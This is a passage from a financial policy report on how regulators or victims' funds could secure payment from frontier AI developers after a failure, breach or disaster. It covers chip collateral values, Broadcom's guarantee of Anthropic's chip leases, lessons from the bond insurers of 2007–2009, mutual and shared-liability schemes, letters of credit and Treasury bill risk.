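where r is the hourly rent, m the hourly running cost, h the hours rented per year and n the years of useful life left. Suppose an H100 costs $0.75 an hour to run and has two years left, with 8,000 rented hours in each. At a rent of $2.35 it is worth $25,600. At $1.70 it is worth $15,200, so a 28 percent fall in rent has cut its value by 41 percent. At $1.00 it is worth $4,000, and at $0.75 nothing. If a better chip shortens its remaining life from two years to one, its value halves again, whatever the rent.

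Rent also depends on the length of the contract. A gigawatt of computing capacity brings in about $40 billion a year on contracts of three to six months, but five-year contracts pay only a quarter to just under half of that (Cape Fear Advisors 2026, in *Adding It Up*). An appraiser who assumed five years of today's short-term rent could overstate a cluster's value by a factor of two to four.

Hardly any sales of used data-center GPUs are on record to show what the chips would resell for, and private sales go unrecorded. The broadest public dataset that Data Gravity found covers three years and 10,911 GPUs, which sold for $26.3 million in total. That is about $2,400 each, so most must have been much older or cheaper models than the H100. CoreWeave's H100 servers were worth at least $30,000 per chip when it first borrowed against them. A beneficiary trying to raise $10 billion would have to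 sell chips worth about 380 times the dataset's total.

Secondary-market estimates put a two- or three-year-old cluster at 50 to 70 percent of its original cost if the buyer takes it over while it is running. If the chips have to be removed, tested and sold in parts, the figure is perhaps 30 to 50 percent, before the cost of installing them elsewhere.

### If one developer fails

In a tight market, a single developer's failure might do the beneficiary little harm. In March 2026, customers struggled to find even 64 H100s or H200s, and all the new capacity due before late summer was already booked. A rival would probably have paid well for a failed developer's running cluster, and might have needed the chips to serve that developer's customers.

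Large clusters are harder to resell. A neocloud can buy a few thousand chips without moving the price, but a frontier developer might put several hundred thousand on the market at once. Few companies could use that many, and each would know that the beneficiary had no other use for them. Selling in stages would reach more buyers, but the beneficiary would be left holding machines that lose value every month.

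### If the whole sector is short of money

*Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) explains why a lender may get the lowest price for a seized asset when many borrowers are failing. A specialized asset is worth most to other companies in the same industry, because they know how to use it. If a company fails because its whole industry is in trouble, those companies are also short of cash and cannot borrow enough to pay what the asset is worth to them. Outsiders may have money, but they bid less because they cannot easily judge the asset's quality and would have to hire someone to run it. Lenders who foresee this lend less against such assets.

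Suppose a cluster is worth $10 billion in normal times, and a slump in demand lowers its value to $7 billion even for the best user. Rival developers and neoclouds can raise only $3 billion, and an infrastructure fund with no experience of running GPUs offers $4.5 billion. The beneficiary takes the fund's offer and loses $5.5 billion, of which $3 billion comes from weaker demand and $2.5 billion from the lack of buyers able both to use the chips and to pay. The presence of one solvent cloud company might improve the outcome only slightly, because if nobody else can outbid the fund, the company can win with an offer just above $4.5 billion.

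Used aircraft provided an early test because airlines often sell them and a given model is much the same whoever owns it. In *Do Asset Fire Sales Exist?*, Pulvino (1998) compared the prices that American airlines received for used narrow-body aircraft, adjusting for differences such as model and age. Airlines with little capacity to borrow sold at an average discount of 14 percent. The discount was present when the industry was depressed but not when it was booming. These airlines were also more likely to sell to buyers outside the industry, such as banks and leasing companies, especially in downturns. Airlines with sound finances bought more planes when prices were low.

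In *Does Industry-wide Distress Affect Defaulted Firms?*, Acharya, Bharath and Srinivasan (2007) studied how much creditors recovered from American companies that defaulted between 1982 and 1999. They counted an industry as distressed if its median stock fell by at least 30 percent in the year of the default. Creditors of companies in distressed industries recovered 10 to 15 cents less on the dollar than other creditors.

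Recoveries fell more where surviving companies were short of cash and where the assets had few uses in other industries, as Shleifer and Vishny would predict. Lower recoveries alone would not prove their argument, because a depressed industry's assets earn less and so really are worth less.

Chips could well do worse than these averages. A narrow-body plane flies for about 25 years and airlines all over the world can use it, so a bank that dislikes the price can park it and wait. If chips lose 20 percent of their value a year, they lose more than a quarter of it during an 18-month wait. AI chips also have few uses outside AI on a similar scale.

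Neoclouds, the natural buyers, were already under strain in late 2026. Feeley argued in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (2026) that lenders now turn away companies whose only income depends on the price of computing, and expected financially strong companies that own power supplies to buy the others' assets at a discount. Feeley quoted Musk's view that most of the 200 or more neoclouds face "guppy-level death and consolidation". Musk's forecast is not neutral, because his company SpaceX competes with neoclouds in renting out chips, but The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* reports similar worries among investors about the neoclouds' debts.

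Chicago Booth warns that if several large developers defaulted together, their chips would reach the second-hand market at the same time. A neocloud that might have bought the chips if only one developer had defaulted would instead be trying to rent out its own, because it would have lost the same developers as customers.

The large cloud companies are the main reason to expect that prices for used chips would not collapse. They earn money from many other businesses and could buy chips that neoclouds could not afford. But they might also be cutting their own orders for new chips, and a company that has just canceled an order has little reason to buy used ones.

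### After a disaster or a broken commitment

An AI disaster could directly remove much of the demand for chips. Suppose governments suspended all large training runs. Developers would move the idle chips to inference, which means running finished models for users, and the added capacity would push down inference rents. Rents for older chips might fall the most. According to SemiAnalysis, many large models run best on Nvidia's newest systems, while training is one of the uses for which the older H100s are still the best value. If governments also restricted the running of models, rents might not cover the cost of electricity.

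The table applies the earlier figures to chips that cost $10 billion new and are two to three years old at the time of the call. The assumptions are that hourly rents fall from $2.35 to $1.70 (their low point in October 2025) in a sector crash and to $1.00 after a disaster, and that running costs are $0.75 an hour.

| Situation | Value at call | Chips needed, at cost when new, to recover $10 billion |
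|---|---|---|
| Single-firm failure, cluster sold while running | $5–7 billion | $14–20 billion |
| Single-firm failure, chips removed and sold | $3–5 billion | $20–33 billion |
| Sector crash, chips removed and sold | $1.8–3.0 billion | $34–56 billion |
| AI disaster with a halt on training | $0.5–0.8 billion | $130–210 billion |

The result in the last row is so poor because the rent is close to the running cost, and small changes in either then have large effects. A short halt would do much less damage. If everyone expected training to resume within three months, a buyer might pay nearly the normal price and wait.

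Chips work best as collateral if the developer breaches its promise during a boom. They would be scarce, so the beneficiary could sell them easily, and the developer would lose more than their market price. In March 2026, a developer that forfeited 100,000 chips could not simply have rented replacements, so it would have had to stop or delay the training run that broke its promise. If it had instead paid a fine of the same value, it could have continued the run.

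But a regulator that took the chips would have to decide who could buy them. The highest bidder might be another frontier developer planning an even larger training run. If the regulator ruled out such buyers for safety reasons, it would exclude the companies that Shleifer and Vishny identify as willing to pay most. Keeping the chips switched off might be a good way to enforce a safety commitment, but it would raise no money for victims.

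### What a beneficiary can actually seize

Chips are of little use without electricity, cooling and a building designed for them, and different companies often own these. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes such an arrangement in Anthropic's computing deals. A special-purpose company owns the racks of Google chips. Five other project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build the data centers, and Fluidstack, a neocloud, rents the buildings and supplies the space to Anthropic. A beneficiary with a claim on the racks alone would have to keep paying for the space and power or move the racks elsewhere, which can reduce the cluster's value from 50 to 70 percent of its original cost to 30 to 50 percent. Feeley expects most of the recoverable value in failed neoclouds to lie in their powered sites and grid connections, with the chips treated as little more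 than inventory.

The beneficiary would also need staff to keep the chips running. About 9 percent of data-center GPUs fail each year, according to McNulty. In a cluster of 200,000, that is about 50 failures a day. A victims' fund could hire a neocloud to do the work, but it would have to find one during the developer's bankruptcy, when the developer's engineers were leaving for other jobs.

Export controls limit who can buy seized chips. Under American rules that took effect on November 19, 2026, exporters need a license for certain advanced chips. Banks in Asia have since delayed some loans for data centers because the borrowers might not get the licenses they need (AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026)). A beneficiary in the United States might face similar delays in selling seized chips abroad, and a government alarmed by an AI disaster could well tighten the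 rules further. The controls can also lower prices in the United States. Parekh expects the latest restrictions on Chinese companies to leave more chips and data-center space available there, at least for a while.

Some developers hold computing capacity as cloud credits, which are prepaid rights to use a provider's machines. A credit may be worth its full face value to the developer but nothing to a beneficiary, because providers commonly forbid customers to sell or transfer credits received as a discount or an investment. Before accepting credits of any kind, a beneficiary would need the provider's written agreement to honor them if the developer fails.

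A long-term rental contract is harder to value, because it carries a duty to pay as well as a right to use the chips. If a developer has agreed to rent chips at $2 an hour and the market rent rises to $3, the contract is worth $1 per remaining hour to someone who can take it over. If the market rent falls to $1.50, the contract is a liability of 50 cents an hour. In a sector crash, the contract therefore loses its value even faster than the chips do. American bankruptcy courts can sometimes transfer a contract to a new customer over the provider's objection, but they require assurance that the new customer will pay. A victims' fund would struggle to promise five years of rent.

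Many developers do not own the chips they use. The special-purpose company that leases Google chips to Anthropic has already pledged them to its own lenders, so Anthropic cannot pledge them too. xAI planned a similar arrangement for its second large cluster, in which a separate company would raise about $20 billion to buy the GPUs and lease them to xAI.

If a developer owns its chips but has borrowed against them, a beneficiary could take a second claim that ranks behind the lenders'. If chips worth $35 billion secure $30 billion of loans, the second claim is worth $5 billion on the day of signing. A fall of one-seventh in the price of the chips would make it worthless. If the chips lost 20 percent of their value a year, that would take about eight months unless the developer was paying down the loans.

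## Guarantees from suppliers, insurers and rival developers

Lenders that don't want to rely on chips alone often ask another company to guarantee the developer's debt. The lender then relies on the guarantor's credit instead of the developer's, so the guarantee helps only if the guarantor can still pay after the event that caused the developer to default.

### What a guarantee is worth at the call

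Let q be the chance that the guarantor has also failed by the time of the call, and R the fraction of its debts that a failed guarantor would still pay. On average, the guarantee is then worth this share of its face value:

1 − q(1 − R)

The guarantor's credit rating is a poor guide to q, the probability that the guarantor fails given that the developer already has, because a rating reflects how likely a company is to fail in general.

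Suppose the developer has a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year, the guarantor has a 0.5 percent chance, and a failed guarantor pays 40 cents on the dollar. The table uses the same normal model as the earlier examples.

| Link between the two companies | Chance that the guarantor has failed too | Average value of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 6% | 96% |
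| Correlation of 0.7 | 12% | 93% |
| Strongest possible | 25% | 85% |

The last row shows the worst case. The guarantor fails in 0.5 percent of years and the developer in 2 percent, so the guarantor can fail in at most a quarter of the years in which the developer fails. Even then, the guarantee keeps 85 percent of its value, compared with 33 percent for AI-sector shares in the earlier example.

The ceiling is less reassuring for rarer events. If an AI disaster has a 0.5 percent chance in a given year, the guarantor could fail in every such disaster and still deserve its good rating. A victims' fund would then get 40 percent.

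### How Broadcom guarantees Anthropic's chips

In June 2026, Apollo, Broadcom and Blackstone announced the AI XPV Platform, a plan to finance Broadcom's chips for AI developers (Apollo, 2026). The first deal is a $35 billion financing of Anthropic's leased chips, which will provide more than a gigawatt of computing.

A separate company buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？* by 张 reports that an Apollo business owns this company and put in $0.8 billion. The other $34.5 billion is debt, which Anthropic's lease payments are meant to repay. According to Epoch AI, the lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, so that the debt does not greatly exceed the collateral.

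| Debt | Amount | Guaranteed by Broadcom | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | Yes | 1 percentage point above US government bonds |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | Yes | 5.75% |
| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | No | 8.5% |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. The proceeds of a sale go first to the senior lenders, and the junior lenders get only what remains after the senior debt is fully repaid. If the proceeds do not cover the senior debt, Broadcom pays the difference, up to the $29 billion maximum given in its quarterly report to investors, *Form 10-Q* (2026).

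Suppose Anthropic defaulted just after the company had borrowed the full $34.5 billion, and before it had repaid any of it.

| Racks sell for | Senior lenders get from the sale | Broadcom pays | Junior lenders get |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | $30 billion | nothing | $3 billion |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | nothing |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | nothing |
| $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $29 billion | nothing |

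The senior lenders lose money only in the last row, where they lose $0.5 billion. The real figures would be somewhat lower, because Anthropic starts paying for the first racks before the last ones arrive. Broadcom's exposure grows as the racks are installed, shrinks as Anthropic pays, and ends after five years.

The A2 lenders accept 2.75 percentage points less interest than the junior lenders, or $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI treats this gap as the most the guarantee could be worth to the A2 lenders, since part of the gap reflects their right to be repaid first. The gap may be slightly larger. Quartz reported that the junior debt sold at face value, but according to 张 it sold for 98 to 99 cents on the dollar, which would put its yield above 8.5 percent.

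A guarantee's value also depends on its conditions. Google backs the rent on the data centers that will house Anthropic's chips. At one of them, Lake Mariner in New York, Google can either pay missed rent and take over the lease or make a payment that goes toward the debt. Its support for each building starts only when that building's lease begins. The project's $3.2 billion of debt still carries an interest rate of 7.75 percent, which Epoch AI attributes partly to possible construction delays and partly to the limits on Google's support.

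Neither guarantee would pay a regulator or a victims' fund, because both cover only missed lease payments. A supplier could in principle guarantee a developer's penalty for breaking a safety commitment, but the supplier would then pay for the developer's breach. The penalty would deter the developer only if the supplier could recover the money from the developer.

### Whether Broadcom could pay

In his article for Chicago Booth, Hepp argues that Broadcom's guarantee is weakest in the conditions that trigger it, because Broadcom's own credit depends on selling AI chips. The terms of the deal support this argument, since Broadcom owes money only if Anthropic defaults and the racks then sell for less than the senior debt. If Anthropic defaulted while chips were scarce, the racks would sell well and Broadcom would owe little. Broadcom would owe the most if demand for the chips collapsed, which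 would also reduce its own sales.

Broadcom, unlike Anthropic, has a long record and other sources of income. In the quarter that ended on May 3, 2026, its software business brought in $7.2 billion of the company's $22.2 billion in revenue and earned $5.6 billion before company-wide costs. Even if the chip business had earned nothing, software profit after interest, but before tax and company-wide costs, would have covered $29 billion in about six quarters. Broadcom also had $19.6 billion of cash and generated $10.5 billion from its operations that quarter.

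In a slump, Broadcom would have other obligations to meet besides the guarantee. It had about $65 billion of debt and $128 billion of binding purchase commitments, mainly for inventory and nearly all due in its 2027 and 2028 financial years. The purchase commitments are more than four times the guarantee, and Broadcom would owe them even if its customers stopped ordering. Customers have in turn made firm commitments to buy about $165 billion from Broadcom, but some of them might be unable to pay in a sector crash. Broadcom's five largest customers accounted for about 45 percent of its revenue.

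Broadcom's software business is also becoming a smaller part of the company. In September, Broadcom (2026) forecast revenue of $34.8 billion for the following quarter. At its May level, software revenue would make up about a fifth of that, down from a third.

Broadcom has since made a larger guarantee. On October 26, banks and Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for more Broadcom chips, again for Anthropic to lease, with deliveries from 2027. According to *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (Broadcom, 2026), Broadcom guarantees an amount equal to the debt with first claim on the chips. The announcement does not give that amount, but if it is 87 percent of the total, as the senior debt was in June, the new guarantee would be about $55 billion and the two together about $84 billion. That is roughly two years of Broadcom's operating cash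 flow at the May rate, and both guarantees depend on the same customer. They would not peak at the same time, since the first shrinks as the second grows.

More guarantees may follow, since the platform is meant to finance over 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028 for developers that include OpenAI. 张 puts the possible chip purchases at up to $700 billion, and reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, was still wary of such guarantees in March. Tan changed course partly because Nvidia was using similar support to sell chips faster. The rating agency S&P judged that the June guarantee would slightly weaken Broadcom's credit.

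Broadcom could probably afford the June guarantee even in a poor year for chips. Hepp's objection gets stronger with each additional guarantee, because one slump could trigger all of them.

### How the bond insurers failed

Hepp compares Broadcom with the bond insurers whose guarantees failed in the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Banks called them monolines because they had traditionally sold only one kind of insurance, guarantees on the bonds of American cities and states. Nearly all had the top credit rating, AAA, and their guarantee made a bond easier to sell.

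In the 2000s, the monolines also began to guarantee securities made from home loans. Banks pooled mortgages and divided the income into slices, some of which had to be paid before others. They then combined slices from many pools into new securities called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). The insurer AIG guaranteed the safest parts of many CDOs until 2005, when it pulled back because lending standards were getting worse. The monolines took over much of this business.

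A CDO looked diversified because it could contain loans from all over the country. But when the housing market turned, the loans went bad together, and so the guarantees fell due at the same time. The market prices of the insured securities soon implied losses far beyond what the monolines could pay. ACA, a small insurer with a lower rating, was the first to collapse, announcing in the fall of 2007 that its equity would be wiped out. Most of the others eventually stopped doing business too.

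The banks held little collateral against this risk. The monolines had used their high ratings to resist posting any, and some contracts required it only after several downgrades. By then the amount owed was so large that demanding it could bankrupt the insurer.

*Counterparty Credit Risk Management in the US Over-the-Counter (OTC) Derivatives Markets* (2011), by the derivatives trade association ISDA, estimates from the accounts of 12 large banks that they took about $54 billion of charges from 2007 to 2010 because they doubted that the monolines would pay.

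In ISDA's example, a bank owns $5 billion of insured CDOs now worth $3 billion, so the guarantee should be worth $2 billion. If the bank expects the insurer to pay only a quarter of that, it takes a charge of $1.5 billion. The $54 billion is therefore the sum of banks' estimates at the time, not of their final losses. At the end of 2010, nearly $18 billion of these charges remained on the banks' books, and the banks might still have recovered some of that money.

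| Bank | Charges, 2007–2010 | Share of the bank's equity in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America and Merrill Lynch | $15.5 billion | 9% |
| Royal Bank of Scotland | $12.0 billion | 12% |
| UBS | $7.8 billion | 19% |
| Citigroup | $7.5 billion | 6% |
| The other seven | $10.7 billion | 3% |

Merrill Lynch, which Bank of America took over at the end of 2008, accounted for $13.5 billion of the first row, more than a third of its 2006 equity. Two of the 12 banks disclosed no charges and ISDA counted them as zero, so the total may be too low.

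A guarantee can be worth much less than the amount it promises. In 2009, UBS canceled guarantees from monoline insurers that should have paid it $6.6 billion, and received about $2 billion. Pengelly's *Going the wrong way*, a Risk magazine article, described banks' claims on these insurers as wrong-way exposures.

The guarantees were still better than nothing. ISDA notes that the monolines absorbed some of the losses and that the banks would have lost more without them. It also argues that firms like these should post collateral from the first day as the value of their promises changes. But ISDA doubts that this would have prevented the losses, because the banks already owned the mortgage securities and nobody else would take on the risk. (ISDA was also defending its members' market. The same paper concludes that ordinary derivatives had caused few losses.)

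Broadcom is in a better position than the monolines were. Its software business depends little on chip prices, and its guarantee to the June lenders shrinks with every lease payment. However, Broadcom mentions no collateral for the guarantee in its description of the agreement. Like the monolines, it is guaranteeing more and more of one kind of asset, largely to win business.

### Mutual insurance among developers

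Developers could also guarantee one another. The mutual insurer that Dattani, Trout and Kvist propose would do this, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends something similar for catastrophes. The latter proposal is modelled on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which American nuclear operators own and which helps enforce safety standards among them. Nuclear Electric mainly covers its members' own losses, such as damage to a power station, rather than claims from the public.

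According to the paper, commercial insurers would probably contribute expertise and some money to an AI mutual, but not most of its capital. Developers would have to supply most of the rest, though the mutual might also pass some risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Its protection for victims would depend on how much its members had paid in before a disaster.

Suppose five developers form a mutual that offers $50 billion of cover. Together they pay in $10 billion, which the mutual keeps in government bonds, and each promises another $8 billion if there is a claim. One of them then causes a disaster and fails.

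| After the disaster | Already paid in | Collected from members | Available to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other four can pay | $10 billion | $32 billion | $42 billion |
| Two of the four can pay | $10 billion | $16 billion | $26 billion |
| None of them can pay | $10 billion | nothing | $10 billion |

The $10 billion already paid into the mutual is safe because it no longer depends on AI companies. The other $40 billion is promised by companies that the same disaster might ruin, and the mutual would collect at most $32 billion of it. Collecting more money up front would protect victims better, but it would tie up cash that developers want to spend on chips.

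### Making rivals liable for the excess

A law could impose a similar guarantee on developers that would not agree to one. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Ben Gil Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay all the damages, the others should pay the rest. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

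Friedman mainly wants to change behavior before an accident. Developers that might have to pay for a rival's disaster would have a reason to watch that rival, share safety tools with it and press for common standards. Sharing the bill also creates a risk of moral hazard. To address this, Friedman prefers that nobody else pay until the responsible company has nothing left. American states protect the customers of failed insurance companies this way, through funds that surviving insurers pay into.

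But those funds can draw on many insurers, which cover cars, homes and businesses in many places, while under a law on frontier AI the money would come from a handful of companies that sell nearly the same product.

Suppose five developers are worth $200 billion each, and one of them causes a disaster that does $300 billion of harm and halves the value of all five. The responsible developer pays its remaining $100 billion. The other four, as guarantors, owe $50 billion each, which they can pay with half of what they have left. If the disaster instead cuts every developer's value by 80 percent, each is worth $40 billion. Victims then get at most $200 billion, and all five developers are bankrupt.

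Shared liability would still have raised the victims' recovery from $40 billion to as much as $200 billion in that second case. The actual figure would be lower, because the developers' lenders and other creditors would compete for the same assets. The law would also make rivals' shares worse collateral, since one developer's failure could leave the others with a huge debt.

Waiting until the responsible company has nothing left could also delay payment, because bankruptcy can take years. Friedman suggests alternatives, such as making the other companies pay once damages pass a fixed sum and treating their payments as loans that the responsible company must repay. Victims might get their money sooner, but the responsible company would have less reason to be careful.

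### Why pooled cover can work for nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up a pool of this kind for American nuclear power, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* treats it as a precedent for AI. After an accident, insurers pay the first $500 million or so, and reactor owners together pay about the next $13 billion. The government is responsible for anything above that, although the act leaves Congress to decide how much to provide.

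The reactor owners' layer is a promise to pay after an accident, with no money set aside in advance. The promise is fairly credible because the cost is split among many reactors. The United States has about 94, so $13 billion comes to roughly $140 million each, and the law spreads the payments over several years. Most owners also have a steady income, because people keep buying electricity after an accident. One of the studies described earlier found that other utilities' shares lost almost nothing on average after Three Mile Island, so most of those companies could probably have contributed.

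Nobody has tested the second layer. Insurers paid the Three Mile Island claims from the first. A worse accident could weaken the pool by closing other companies' reactors. Japan eventually shut down all of its reactors after Fukushima. In a shutdown like that, owners with gas or coal plants could still sell electricity, but a company with only nuclear plants would lose its income just when it had to pay into the pool.

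A layer of the same size might work for AI if a single developer failed. Four surviving developers would owe $3.25 billion each. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's revenue at more than $47 billion a year as of May 2026, so its share would be about 7 percent of a year's revenue. Covering $100 billion of damages would require $25 billion from each of the four. If governments had also suspended their models, the developers would have little revenue to pay it with.

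*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes government cover for losses on that scale. The government can usually still borrow when companies cannot, and it could require better security or charge premiums in return for promising to cover the top layer. The nuclear scheme has earned it a modest net profit. But taxpayers would bear the largest losses, so the paper proposes that insurers and developers pay first.

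### Whether all the developers could run out of money together

A pool can cover losses only to the extent that its members can still pay, and developers could run short of money at the same time for several reasons. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists an AI catastrophe, new regulation or disappointing profits as events that could destroy confidence in the sector and make credit scarce. Developers also share customers, lenders and suppliers, as the previous sections described.

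Their leases add to this risk. At the interest rates in the June deal, repaying $34.5 billion in equal installments over five years takes about $8 billion a year. Anthropic owes roughly that much regardless of its revenue. If the October deal had similar terms, it would add about $15 billion a year once all the chips arrived. A developer with bills of this size could run short of cash well before its revenue reached zero.

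The exception is Google DeepMind, because its parent, Alphabet, has advertising income. After a crash, a guarantee from a pool of five developers might therefore in practice be a guarantee from Alphabet alone. That would be valuable, but Alphabet would also have other losses. 张 reports that Alphabet owns about 14 percent of Anthropic, and Google has already agreed to support the rent on the data centers Anthropic will use.

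### Letters of credit and the banks behind them

A developer can also buy a guarantee from a bank. With a letter of credit, the bank promises to pay the beneficiary as soon as the beneficiary presents certain documents, such as a regulator's written statement that the developer has broken a rule. The bank then tries to recover the money from the developer. If the developer is bankrupt, the bank normally bears the loss and the beneficiary still gets paid.

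A bank that issues a letter of credit will usually want collateral of its own. If it accepts AI shares, the wrong-way risk moves from the beneficiary to the bank, which is better able to price the risk and absorb a loss. The beneficiary is worse off only if the loss helps bring down the bank. Letters of credit tend to run for a year at a time, so the beneficiary needs the right to collect if the bank refuses to renew.

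In late 2025, large American banks had promised about $450 billion of business loans to industries close to AI, and borrowers had drawn about $150 billion of this, according to the Chicago Fed staff article *Tail Risk for Banks Posed by Investments in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On average, the drawn loans equaled 9 percent of a bank's tier 1 capital, the core funds that absorb its losses, and the total promised equaled about 25 percent.

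The larger figure matters more in a crisis, because companies in trouble tend to borrow all they can before they default. According to the paper, trouble could also spread between these industries. If software companies cut their spending, then chipmakers, electricity suppliers and data centers would lose business and might default too.

If the American banks had lent everything they had promised to AI-related industries, every borrower had defaulted and the banks had recovered 60 cents on the dollar, they would have lost about 10 percent of their tier 1 capital. That would be painful, but most should survive. By comparison, the 12 banks in ISDA's study lost about $204 billion on mortgages, or 25 percent of their 2006 equity, and governments had to rescue several of them. To suffer as badly, the American banks would have to lose everything they had promised.

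The Chicago Fed's figures could be too high or too low. They cover whole industries, including software and electricity companies that have little to do with AI, but leave out loans to private-credit funds and other lenders that in turn finance AI, because the researchers could not measure these reliably. They also predate both of the 2026 deals for Anthropic's chips. The figures are averages, and about a third of the banks had promised loans worth more than 20 percent of their tier 1 capital to energy and chip companies alone.

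Letters of credit would add to this exposure. US law generally limits a national bank's unsecured lending to any one borrower to 15 percent of the bank's capital, and most letters of credit count toward that limit. A bank with $100 billion of capital could therefore issue at most about $15 billion in letters of credit for one developer, and less if it had already lent to that developer.

The wrong-way risk in a letter of credit depends heavily on which bank issues it. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley arranged the main part of the October financing for Anthropic's chips. Any of them that kept some of that debt and also issued a letter of credit for Anthropic could lose money on both if Anthropic failed. A similarly strong bank with few AI loans would be safer for the beneficiary, and several such banks would be safer still.

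## Assets that keep their value and what they cost

A beneficiary that does not want to rely on a guarantor can hold an asset whose value does not depend on the AI industry. The table compares five such assets with prepaid catastrophe cover, in which investors put up the payout money before any disaster happens. Treasury bills are US government debts that fall due within a year.

| Asset | Single-firm failure | Sector crash | AI disaster | Breach in a boom |
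|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank deposit | Full value | Full value unless the bank has lent too much to AI companies | Full value, but out of reach if payments stop | Full value, though it does not grow with the gain from the breach |
| Treasury bills | Full value | Full value and easy to sell, because investors want safety | Full value unless the disaster stops payments or wrecks public finances | Same as a deposit |
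| 30-year Treasury bonds | Little effect | Probably gain, because interest rates tend to fall | Uncertain, because investors want safety but the government may borrow far more | Probably lose, if fast growth raises interest rates |
| Gold | Little effect | Usually holds up, but investors may sell it to raise cash | Probably holds up, because no issuer can fail | May lose if interest rates rise |
| Bitcoin | Little effect | Probably falls with other risky assets | Could lose most of its value if AI weakens its cryptography | Unpredictable |
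| Prepaid catastrophe cover | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays in full if the event fits the contract's definition | Pays nothing |

Treasury bills do well in every column, so they are the natural standard for judging the others.

### How cash and government debt could fail

A bank deposit is a loan to the bank. US deposit insurance covers $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so nearly all of a $10 billion deposit would depend on the bank staying solvent. Treasury bills in a custody account are safer because the customer owns them and the custodian's creditors have no claim on them.

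A money market fund, which buys short-term debt and aims to keep each share worth $1, may still lose value. In September 2008, the $65 billion Reserve Fund held $785 million of debt from the investment bank Lehman Brothers, little more than 1 percent of its assets. When Lehman failed, the fund cut its share price to 97 cents, and investors pulled about $172 billion out of money market funds before the government promised to insure them. A fund that may buy only Treasury bills avoids the risk of a company defaulting on its debt.

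The US government borrows in a currency it can create, so it should always be able to repay its Treasury bills, but it may sometimes pay late. In 1979 the Treasury paid some holders of maturing bills late after a dispute in Congress over the debt limit and a breakdown in its office equipment. An AI-assisted attack on banks, or on the computers that record who owns government debt, could cause a much longer delay. A victims' fund could not spend the money during that delay, even though it would still exist. Splitting the collateral between custodians with separate computer systems would reduce this risk.

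A disaster could also damage public finances. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that the worst cases would need government money, and a government that has lost tax revenue might pay for the rescue by letting prices rise. If prices rose by 10 percent a year for two years, $10 billion would buy only what $8.3 billion buys today. Treasury bills would probably make up part of this loss, because the interest on new bills tends to rise with inflation, but a deposit that paid no interest would make up none of it.

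### Why maturity matters if AI raises interest rates

Rising interest rates lower the price of existing bonds, and the longer a bond has left to run, the more it loses.

AI could raise interest rates by adding to the demand for loans, as companies borrow to build data centers. People who expect AI to make them richer may also save less, which would reduce the supply. Rates rose in 2026. Wolf Street's *US Government Sold $728 Billion of Treasuries this Week* (2026) reported that yields at October's auctions of three-, 10- and 30-year debt were the highest in more than 20 years. The *Report to the Secretary of the Treasury* by the Treasury Borrowing Advisory Committee, a group of bankers and investors, attributed the market's expectation of higher rates to stronger economic activity and the borrowing that goes with it, disrupted energy supplies, and the Federal Reserve's first rate increase.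 AI spending may account for some of the activity and borrowing, but the energy disruption and the Federal Reserve's increase would have raised rates without it.

Thirty-year bonds yielded 5.046 percent at auction in May and 5.441 percent on November 12, according to 每日经济新闻's *美国财政部拍卖250亿美元30年期国债，得标利率5.441%，投标倍数2.36* (2026). At the November yield, $10 billion of the May bonds would have been worth about $9.4 billion, a loss of more than twice the interest they had paid in those six months.

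The next table shows the effect of larger changes, starting from the yields on December 3. Those were 4.86 percent for two years, 5.07 percent for 10 years and 5.42 percent for 30 years, according to 第一财经's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026). The bill yield of 4.06 percent comes from a November auction reported in 东方财富网's *美国财政部拍卖国债 三个月期国债得标利率4.060% 拍卖六个月期国债得标利率4.145%* (2026).

| Maturity | Change in value if yields rise by 2 points | Change in value if yields fall by 2 points |
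|---|---|---|
| Three months | −0.5% | +0.5% |
| Two years | −3.7% | +3.9% |
| 10 years | −14% | +17% |
| 30 years | −24% | +37% |

Long bonds look attractive in the last column because investors often buy them when shares fall, but they can also lose value along with AI shares. On December 4, 2026, when the Philadelphia chip index lost 6.4 percent, Treasury yields fell by 0.06 to 0.09 percentage points at every maturity (每日经济新闻's *美国国债收益率延续跌势，各期限债券日内下跌6至9个基点* (2026)). A 30-year bond would have gained about 1 percent. But two days earlier, long bonds and AI shares were both falling, as the 10-year yield climbed to 5.07 percent and Nasdaq 100 futures were down 1 percent (EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Yield Hits 5.07% as Nvidia Gains Fade After Hours* (2026)).

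A boom could be worse for long bonds than a crash. If AI were driving up growth and interest rates, the bonds a developer had posted as collateral would be worth less just when the developer gained most from breaking its promise, and a regulator that seized them after a breach would collect less.

Inflation-protected bonds do not solve this problem, because they still lose value when investors demand a higher return above inflation. A 10-year inflation-protected Treasury bond yielded 2.93 percent on December 3, and a two-point rise in that yield would cut its price by about 16 percent, slightly more than the same rise would cut the price of an ordinary bond.

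On December 1, traders were confident that the Federal Reserve would raise rates again on December 9 (Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026)). Higher rates hurt owners of long bonds but slightly help holders of three-month bills, who receive the full face value within a few weeks and can then buy new bills at the higher rate.

### Gold

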